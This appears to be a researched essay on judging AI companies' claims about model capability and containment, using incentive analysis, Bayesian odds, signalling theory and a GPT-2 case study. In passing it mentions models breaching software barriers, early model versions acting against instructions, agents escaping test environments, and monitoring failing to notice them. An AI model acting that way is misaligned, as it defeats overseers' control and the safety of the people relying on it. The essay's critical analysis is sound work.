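# How far to trust AI companies' claims about the power and containment of their models

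## What do AI companies claim about their models, and what do they stand to gain?

Most of what the public knows about the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publish statements about what their newest models can do, how dangerous those abilities might be, and how well the company can control them. Legislators, customers, journalists and investors rely on these statements, and the companies stand to gain or lose a great deal of money and influence depending on what those people conclude.

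A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may lose that status within months. Some laws instead define the term by the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In everyday use, though, companies apply the label to their own products. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into software, as "our most capable frontier model to date" in its *System Card* (2026).

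A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do, such as find software flaws or carry out research. Some capability claims are easy to test, such as a score on a public exam, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the exam. But people outside the company can't verify a claim that the model speeds up the company's own research.

A containment claim is about whether a developer can keep a model within the systems, permissions and tasks the developer has set. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's internal infrastructure. Anthropic made a containment claim when it reported that the review went well.

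A model could in principle be very powerful and perfectly obedient, or weak and unruly, so evidence for a claim about a model's power is not automatically evidence for a claim about its containment, or vice versa. In practice the two are related. The barriers that confine a model are largely made of software, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software may be good at finding flaws in those barriers. A company that advertises this skill therefore raises a question about its own controls.

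### Where the claims appear, and who checks them first

The most familiar channel is the launch post, a web page announcing a new model or product. Company staff write and approve it, and nobody else has to see it beforehand. Funding announcements are written and approved the same way. When OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised $122 billion, the post described GPT-5.4 as "our most capable model yet, with meaningful gains in intelligence", but gave no test result in support. It would be a mistake to read this claim, made in a funding announcement, as a laboratory finding.

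Executives' essays and interviews get no more outside checking than launch posts, and they usually concern the future, so there is less in them to check. In an essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagined AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that two years later the company used nearly the same phrase in its prospectus to describe where it is heading, as part of the case for buying its shares.

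System cards, the reports that developers publish with a model to give its test results and safety assessment, are more substantial. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the model's tendency to act against instructions, among other topics. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups for testing, including government organisations, and took their results into account. But the developer still writes the document, and no outside body has to approve the text. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, because it did not match the latest version of Eleos's own report. The error may well have been harmless, but it shows that readers of a system card get outside findings through the developer's summary unless the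 outside group also publishes them.

Incident disclosures describe something that went wrong, such as an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) going beyond its assigned task. The developer usually runs the investigation, using its own logs, and has a large say in when the account appears and how much it contains. The exception is an incident with a victim outside the company, because the victim has its own logs, which make it much harder for the developer to slant the account.

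Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI could go "quite wrong". Nobody verifies such testimony beforehand, but members can question the witness on the spot, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

Investor documents get the most scrutiny in advance. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and noted that it could go public only after the SEC completed its review. Lawyers and banks also review the document, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, counts 22 banks behind Anthropic's. The filing contains information that a launch post has no reason to include, such as Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue over the nine months to September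 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms.

A prospectus is much better evidence about a company's revenue than about its model's capability. Accountants audit the annual accounts, and SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but they do not certify that the business is sound. Nobody in the process has the job of testing whether the model can do what the company expects of it.

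### Four ways to mislead

Outright falsehood is only one way for a company's statement to mislead, and probably not the most common. People who disagree about whether to trust a statement often argue only about whether the company would lie.

Falsehood here means asserting something that one knows, or could easily have found out, is untrue. It is riskier for a company when someone else holds the evidence. Even small details can be hard for outsiders to check. For example, Anthropic removed from its system card a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nothing suggests the error was deliberate, but an outside reader could hardly have caught it, because only Anthropic had the transcript.

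Selective reporting is publishing true results while leaving out others that would change the impression. A developer might, for example, run thirty tests and publish only the twenty flattering results. A commercial example is OpenAI's funding post, which reports monthly revenue, weekly users, subscribers, growth in coding customers and tokens (fragments of text) processed per minute, but gives no figure for losses.

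Framing changes how facts are presented without changing the facts. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 are a good example. According to Franzen, the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, and an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion over the same six months. All three figures are true. Most of the net loss is an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's own valuation had gone up, and the adjusted figure leaves out staff pay in shares. A writer can make the company look ruined or healthy by choosing which figure to report.

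Safety claims allow the same choice of framing. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures", meaning the one that most reliably behaves as its makers intend. It also judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low but higher than for its earlier models. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. To its credit, Anthropic published both statements, but anyone who repeats only one makes the model sound either safer or more dangerous than the two together suggest.

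The remaining possibility is that people whose position depends on a belief are sincerely mistaken. This is the hardest to detect because there is no deceit to find. Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world is more likely to apply for a job at an AI company than someone who thinks AI is overblown, and after joining will work among people who agree. Staff may also have a financial stake. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the day the company listed, which left 90% whose value depended on the later market price. None of this makes their beliefs false, but it does make their sincerity weak evidence of accuracy. This has some practical importance because Anthropic's assessment of how far Mythos Preview could do research on its own included a survey of the company's staff.

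Companies may also err by understating the danger. An engineer who has spent a year building a containment system has a motive to believe that it works.

### What outsiders cannot see

All of this would matter less if outsiders could check the companies' claims themselves. They mostly cannot do so for the questions people most want answered, because only the developers have the relevant evidence.

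Outsiders may have no way to test a company's claims about an unreleased model. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company published the system card on 7 April. Outsiders had no published assessment of the model during those six weeks, and even after publication only a limited group of partners could use it. Anyone other than the partners and testers who doubted the claims about its abilities could not try it.

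Releasing a model helps outsiders check a company's claims about it, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic keeps some versions of a model unreleased, including snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which it uses in some of its risk evaluations. If an outsider asks the public version for help with a weapon and it refuses, the outsider learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them.

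Training records are also closed. The company describes its training data as a proprietary mix, so an outsider who suspects that a high score reflects memorised answers cannot check the data. Internal logs, which record what a model did when staff set it to work, are often the only evidence about containment. Anthropic's system card describes problematic actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview, which readers know about because the company chose to disclose them. Readers cannot tell from the card whether there were other episodes that the company left out or did not notice.

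### Valuations, revenue and share offerings

The money at stake has grown very quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times that of the year before. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. Dina adds that $11.6 billion of this came in the second quarter, when the company made its first operating profit, $974 million, and that Anthropic had reportedly given investors a third-quarter revenue figure of $16.8 billion.

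Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that its value briefly rose above $2 trillion during the day and that the shares closed at just over $97. That closing price implies a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

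OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from its own announcements and unnamed sources and deserve a little more caution. On 31 March 2026 it reported a valuation of $852 billion and revenue of $2 billion a month. In early November Reuters reported that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but by 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it expected.

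The timing of OpenAI's share offering has also changed. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). At the start of December, the plan was to list in the first half of 2027.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites the *Wall Street Journal* in putting OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Its operating loss in the last quarter was $13.5 billion. The annualised revenue figure is partly a projection, because OpenAI combines current subscriptions with an estimate of a year's usage based on recent usage.

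Both companies need outside money because their revenue, though massive, is not keeping pace with their spending (Primack 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). One equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125 billion in rent over five years.

Claims about models can affect Anthropic's share price, which rests mainly on beliefs about what future models will do. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% change in what investors think the company is worth comes to $15 billion, nearly as much as its sales in a quarter. Investors' beliefs vary widely. The investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share on the day Anthropic sold its stock at $83. Many of the people forming these beliefs have no technical means of testing them. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for retail investors. OpenAI's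 round in March took in more than $3 billion from individuals.

At least one contract ties funding to capability. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A claim to have reached the milestone could therefore be worth $35 billion to OpenAI, which is rare for a capability claim. Amazon presumably has some say in whether the milestone has been reached.

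### What each audience rewards

AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, but which claims they gain from exaggerating depends on the audience. A company addresses several audiences at once, and they do not all reward the same claims. The table shows the direction in which each audience pushes the company's claims. Its entries are inferences from what the audience can give or withhold, and nobody has measured how strong these incentives are.

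| Audience | Claims about the model's power | Claims about the company's control |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Overstate | Overstate |
| Customers | Overstate, within what they can test | Overstate |
| Recruits | Overstate | Mixed: some want a safe employer, some an unsolved problem |
| Lawmakers | Overstate to win support or rules; understate to avoid restrictions | Overstate to avoid restrictions; understate to argue for rules |
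| Courts hearing claims of harm, and insurers | Understate | Overstate |
| Courts hearing investors' claims | Understate | Understate |

Customers are the audience best placed to punish exaggeration. In the first half of 2026, 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage-based sales, in which customers pay for what they consume, and Franzen notes that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment. A customer who finds the model worse than advertised can just use less of it. Something like this may have happened to OpenAI, where insiders blamed flat autumn revenue largely on GPT-6.2's disappointing debut. Customers can't respond this way to exaggerated claims about a model that stays inside the company, because they never use it.

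Customers have a plainer interest in claims about control. A business that gives an agent its files and passwords wants to hear that the agent will stay within its permissions. If it does not, the customer may find out through an expensive failure, but a failure that happens once in a hundred thousand tasks will not show up in a trial period.

There is less evidence about recruits. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in six months, so it clearly values talent highly. Ambitious people like to work on whatever seems most important, which gives the company a reason to make large claims about its models' power. Safety researchers, however, might prefer a company that admits it has not solved the control problem to one that claims it has.

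How a company benefits from describing its models to lawmakers depends on what it wants from them. A firm seeking public money or protection from foreign rivals benefits from making its models sound powerful, while one that fears a licensing regime benefits from making them sound ordinary and well behaved. Some critics argue that a firm may even want strict rules if its competitors would find them harder to meet. Relations with government are also a business risk. *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Deccan Chronicle, mentions the company's conflict with the Trump administration alongside AI systems acting on their own.

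Courts have two rows in the table because two kinds of lawsuit reward opposite claims about control. In one kind, an agent causes damage and the victim sues. The company would want to show that the harm was hard to foresee and that its precautions were sound, and its own past warnings about the model's dangers could undermine that defense. Insurance also gives companies a reason to make their products look safe, since safer-looking products are cheaper to cover, but an insurer may refuse to pay if the company hid a known risk.

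If a company's share price collapses and investors sue, its best defence is to have told them beforehand everything that might go wrong, which is why prospectuses read so gloomily. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with autonomous systems, that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Careful securities lawyers would want such warnings included whether they thought the danger likely or remote, however startling the warnings look on their own. The risk of legal action is real. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic on product safety and security, among other things.

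No single motive explains everything a company says, and a critic who looks hard enough can find some way the company could benefit from almost any statement. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A bank's head of security may read that as a reason to seek access, a regulator as a reason to restrict the model, and an investor as a reason to pay more for the shares.

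The announcement both helped and hurt Anthropic. We cannot judge whether it was true from the company's motive, because Anthropic stood to gain from people believing the model could do these things whether or not it could. We need evidence that would probably have been different if the claim were false.

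## How much should a claim from an interested party change a listener's mind?

A company's announcement is evidence for what it announces only if the company would have been less likely to make it had it been false. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence, turns this idea into arithmetic. The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true gives it odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then:

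*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves a listener's odds unchanged, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls it neutral. Milgrom's results imply that, for a claim that is either true or false, one piece of news is more favourable than another to every listener, whatever they believed beforehand, exactly when its ratio is higher. A sceptic and an enthusiast about AI can therefore start from very different odds and still agree about how strong a piece of evidence is.

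### A worked example

Suppose a company announces that its new model is a large advance. (The numbers here are invented.) A listener gave this a 20% chance beforehand, and thinks the company would make the announcement 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.475, a probability of about 32%. The change is modest because a company with an ordinary model would have said the same thing half the time.

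An outside laboratory then runs a test that a large advance would pass 80% of the time and an ordinary model 10% of the time. The model passes, so the ratio is 8, the odds rise to 3.8, and the probability rises to about 79%. If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.9 and the probability would have fallen to about 10%.

This multiplication works only if the test is independent of the company. Suppose the company commissioned five such tests and publicised only one that the model passed. If the results are otherwise unrelated, an ordinary model would pass at least one of the five 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a large advance would almost always pass one. The ratio drops from 8 to about 2.4, and the listener's estimate should be 54%. A listener who didn't know about the other four tests would still estimate 79%. If the laboratory had only repeated the company's own figures,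 its report would have a ratio of 1 and the listener's estimate should stay at 32%.

The hardest number to estimate is the 50%, the chance that the company would make the announcement if it were false. One way to estimate it is to check how the company described earlier models that turned out to be ordinary. Economists have approached the same problem by working out when a self-interested speaker has reason to tell the truth.

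### Talk that nobody can check

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. It can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would be bored in an easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in a hard job when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the hard job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing.

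*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker with private information whose interests partly match a listener's. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports only which band the truth lies in. The closer their interests, the more informative the message can be.

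For example, suppose a model's true ability lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely as far as the listener knows, and the company wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points too high. The listener can't trust an exact figure, because the company would always add 10, but can trust a report of which of two broad bands the model falls in. Let "modest" mean 0 to 30 and "strong" mean 30 to 100, so that the listener guesses 15 on hearing "modest" and 65 on hearing "strong". A company whose model is at 25 wants the listener to believe 35. Saying "modest" leaves the guess 20 points too low, but saying "strong" would put it 30 points too high, so the company truthfully says "modest". If the company wanted to add just 5 points, three bands would be possible, and if it wanted to add 25 or more, no division into bands would work and the listener should ignore the claim.

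The example assumes that the company does not want the listener to overestimate the model too much, and that both sides know how large the company's bias is. The first assumption fits customers who pay by usage, since they can leave if the model disappoints them. It fits investors much less well, because a company about to sell shares is in much the same position as Sally, who wants the better-paid job. The second assumption is also doubtful, because outsiders cannot tell which audience a company most wanted to impress.

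Most corporate statements, however, carry some penalty for lying. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a range from cheap talk, which carries no such penalty, to facts that the speaker can withhold but not falsify. An executive's prediction about the next decade is close to cheap talk, while revenue in an audited prospectus is near the other end.

### When silence is bad news

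In the worked example, silence would have been stronger evidence than the announcement was. A company with a large advance would stay silent only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for a company with an ordinary model. A listener who heard no announcement should therefore lower their estimate of the probability of a large advance from 20% to about 2%.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, carried this reasoning to its extreme. A seller knows how many apples are in a box, but buyers know only that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller cannot lie because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six. In this process, which economists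 call unravelling, every seller with at least one apple gains by speaking up, so the truth comes out even though no law requires it.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several facts about a product, assuming the buyer can tell whether he is holding anything back. Milgrom then considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Selective reporting does not fool this buyer, who knows how many facts there are.

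Outsiders rarely know what an AI company knows about its models, and may not know whether it ran a particular test at all. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, found that unravelling, in which listeners' suspicion of silence pushes speakers to disclose what they know, breaks down when listeners are unsure what the speaker knows. If a developer publishes nothing on whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer may have found that the model can, found that it can't, or never tested for it.

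Many capability claims are also too vague to verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because the doctor hasn't said what "best" means. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.4 as its "most capable model yet" has much the same problem.

Secrecy on safety grounds is harder to interpret, because the company may have a good reason to say nothing. Publishing the details of a zero-day vulnerability before the software's maker has fixed it would help attackers, and so would publishing a model's advice on making a weapon. Suppose that companies with impressive results would normally withhold the evidence 5% of the time and companies with poor results 90% of the time. Silence is then 18 times as likely when the results are poor as when they are impressive. If safety concerns raise those rates to 80% and 95%, the ratio falls to about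 1.2, and a listener can infer almost nothing from silence.

Honest and dishonest companies can both say they must withhold details until a flaw is fixed, so the useful evidence is what a company does about the secrecy. It could show the details to an outside body under a confidentiality agreement, or publish them once the flaw is fixed. If it stays silent after the danger has passed, that should count against it, as silence normally would.

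### Costly signals

A speaker who can't prove a claim may be able to support it by doing something that would not make sense if the claim were false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as the example. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Each unit of education takes effort and money worth 1 to a less productive worker and 0.5 to a more productive one. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer pays all workers what they are worth. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would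 have the same result.

In Spence's model, education works as a signal even if it teaches nothing, as long as better workers can get it more easily. Spence calls this the critical assumption, and points out that if it fails, everyone will invest in the signal in the same way and the employer will learn nothing from it. So a company's sacrifice supports its claim only if the sacrifice would be harder to bear for a company that didn't believe the claim. Delaying a release, for example, may not meet this test, because a company whose model is unreliable or too expensive to run may lose little by holding it back, and can present the delay as caution.

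Warranties more plausibly meet the condition. Grossman considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. A promise to compensate buyers for breakdowns costs the maker of a reliable product much less than it costs the maker of a bad one. A developer that agreed to pay for any damage its agents did outside their permissions would give this kind of evidence about containment, though the promise would be worth little in a disaster that caused more damage than the company could pay for.

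Reputation can sometimes make a claim credible too. Workers in Spence's model look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that exaggerates today may be believed less at its next launch. This only works if people discover the exaggeration, which they may never do if the claim was about an unreleased model. Reputation also restrains a company less when a lot of money depends on a single event, such as a first sale of shares.

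### Admissions that may not hurt

People do not often say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them, and American courts rely on this. They generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. But when the speaker is unavailable to testify, the *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a statement that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true", because it was so contrary to the speaker's financial interest or so likely to expose the speaker to liability.

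A statement counts as against interest only if the harm to the speaker is apparent when it is made, and that depends on context. Admitting to a debt of $500 is normally against one's interest, but not during a dispute over whether the debt is $1,000. A company that admits to a minor lapse while denying a serious one is in a similar position. Even when a statement is against interest, and so unlikely to be a lie, the speaker may still be mistaken.

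An admission can be credible without making the statements around it credible. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the self-damaging parts of a confession. It noted that one of the best ways to lie is to "mix falsehood with truth", particularly truth that makes the speaker look bad. When a system card describes a model's misbehaviour and then concludes that the overall risk is low, the description may deserve more trust than the conclusion.

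Admissions of danger are hard to weigh because they can alarm regulators and attract investors at once, as with the announcement about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. A developer might have a 70% chance of saying that its model could break into banks if that were true, and a 35% chance if it were false, for a ratio of only 2. Customers and investors would both dislike an admission that the company's monitoring failed for two weeks to notice an agent outside its test environment. Even if companies admitted to such failures only 30% of the time when they happened, and invented them 1% of the time when they hadn't, the ratio would be 30.

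Some disclosures embarrass a company but also make its model look impressive. For example, an escape from a test environment shows weak control, but it may also show that the model is capable. A listener can reasonably accept that the escape happened and still want independent evidence of how much ingenuity it took.

### Motives, including those of critics

A company's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. In the worked example, a company with the strongest possible motive would announce a large advance 95% of the time whether or not it had one. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the listener's belief would stay at 20%. It should fall below that only if the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false, which might happen if companies with truly dangerous models tended to keep quiet about them. The motive is also irrelevant to evidence that others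 can check for themselves, such as a test score that anyone can reproduce.

Ignoring the company's motive is also a large mistake. A listener who treated the company as a disinterested expert, who would wrongly announce a large advance only 10% of the time, would use a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and be 70% confident in the claim instead of 32%.

Courts avoid both errors by letting a biased witness testify and letting the jury hear about the bias. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), a defence witness in a bank robbery case belonged to the same prison gang as the defendant. The Supreme Court described bias as a relationship that may lead a witness to slant testimony "unconsciously or otherwise", and held that proof of it is "almost always relevant". According to Justia's summary, shared membership of an organisation is evidence of bias even without proof that the witness adopted its beliefs. By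 the same reasoning, an AI researcher's shares in their employer are relevant to how we weigh their testimony, even if nobody can show that the shares affected it.

The same test applies to critics. Minnesota's rule on witness bias (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 1990) allows evidence of a witness's interest "for or against any party". A firm that sells a competing product gains when customers decide that a rival's model is overhyped. A campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened of AI, and an academic who has argued for years that language models are a dead end, or that they will kill everyone, would be embarrassed to be wrong. These interests matter even if none of the critics is lying. Suppose a rival would dismiss the company's announcement 90% of the time if it were hollow and 60% of the time if it were sound. The dismissal is then 1.5 times as likely if the announcement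 is hollow, so it lowers the listener's confidence in the claim from 32% to about 24%.

Many critics have also never used the model. If a critic would have written the same article whatever the model was like, the article is not evidence about the model, however honest it is, though it may contain a good argument that readers can assess on its merits. Ten critics who all rely on one analysis should count as roughly one critic. But critics, like companies, can make statements against their own interest. A rival that tests the model might concede that it is a large advance 20% of the time if that were true and 2% of the time if it were not. The ratio for that concession would be 10, which is higher than the ratio for the outside laboratory's test.

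## Was GPT-2 too dangerous to release?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. According to Hugh Zhang's essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), no AI lab had previously refused to publish its work on safety grounds. Sceptics still bring up the case when a company warns about a new model. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, so people have had seven years to observe any harm it did.

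GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, it continued them one word at a time. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could stay coherent for about a page, but not reliably. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics only about half its samples were reasonable.

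### From "concerns" to "too dangerous"

In the post, OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as its reason for withholding the model and did not use the word "dangerous". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI said these concerns applied to large language models in general, called the decision an experiment, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

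The next day the Independent ran a story by Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Wired's headline, which Robitzki cited in Futurism, was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Both headlines turned a doubt about a type of technology into a verdict on one product, and the Independent attributed that verdict to OpenAI. Cockburn quoted the milder wording further down, where fewer people would have read it. The Irish site TechCentral.ie kept OpenAI's phrase in its headline, *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’* (2019), so the exaggeration was avoidable. But it persisted until at least November, when the full model came out and The Verge's headline, as reposted by Slashdot, still attributed to OpenAI the claim that the model was "too dangerous to share".

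OpenAI deserves some of the blame for the headlines, because it could have guessed what they would be when it briefed the press about a model it was holding back for safety reasons. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, in an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models at all. OpenAI later explained that it had meant only that it wasn't sure the model was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had got to see the large model but researchers had not.

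### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over the course of 2019.

| Month | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model while OpenAI held back the larger ones |
| May | 355 million | The risk of misuse was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
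| August | 774 million | It had found little evidence of misuse and many useful applications, and had learned from outside partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had still found no strong evidence of misuse, and the text was only slightly more convincing than the previous version's |

In its November post, OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan". The February announcement contained no such plan, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI may have had the plan all along, but it had not told anyone outside the company.

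The delay produced evidence about whether people would believe GPT-2's news stories. In an early Cornell University study, which used samples selected by a person, 72% of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, as OpenAI reported in August. A later Cornell study removed the human selection and scored credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model released in November scored 6.91. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's follow-up report, adds that many readers who noticed inaccuracies explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The worry about fake news therefore had some basis. The scores also suggest that the August release mattered more than the November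 one, which got most of the attention.

OpenAI's best detector recognised the full GPT-2 model's output about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a practical system would need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is also right about 95% of human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, showed that extra training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies.

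OpenAI watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns before, and saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media coverage, so the alarming headlines may have caused much of the interest in misuse that OpenAI recorded.

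This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Forums reveal little about criminal groups or governments, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the full model to the public until November, so the lack of observed misuse before then was mostly evidence about the smaller versions.

### The replications

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on interviews with AI researchers, puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. It also notes that a Google cloud team was keen to help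 such projects for free.

Withholding the model therefore could not have kept it from governments or large companies, which had the most to gain from it. Eric Zelikman made this point even while defending OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), and he expected a copy to be online within months. But OpenAI could delay people with less money and skill. Shevlane calls the result a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months to download a comparable model. Some other developers followed OpenAI's example, including the Allen Institute for AI, which held back the larger versions of its news generator, Grover.

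Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like it were the best available tools for identifying their own output. OpenAI's tests partly contradict him. A detector built on a different model, RoBERTa, did better than one built on a GPT-2 of the same capacity. OpenAI had also published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May so that others could train detectors.

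The delay may also have encouraged imitators. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong (Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*). He also estimates that training it cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the 2024 cost of training a model in the same class at $20. Leaks can undermine a staged release much faster. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model 12 days later (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023)).

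### A publicity stunt?

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the widely used software library Keras, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. They had some evidence, since OpenAI had briefed journalists first, chosen its samples by hand, as it admitted in a footnote, and ended the announcement with a recruitment pitch. Zhang argued that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly, and that outsiders could not verify extraordinary claims about a closed model.

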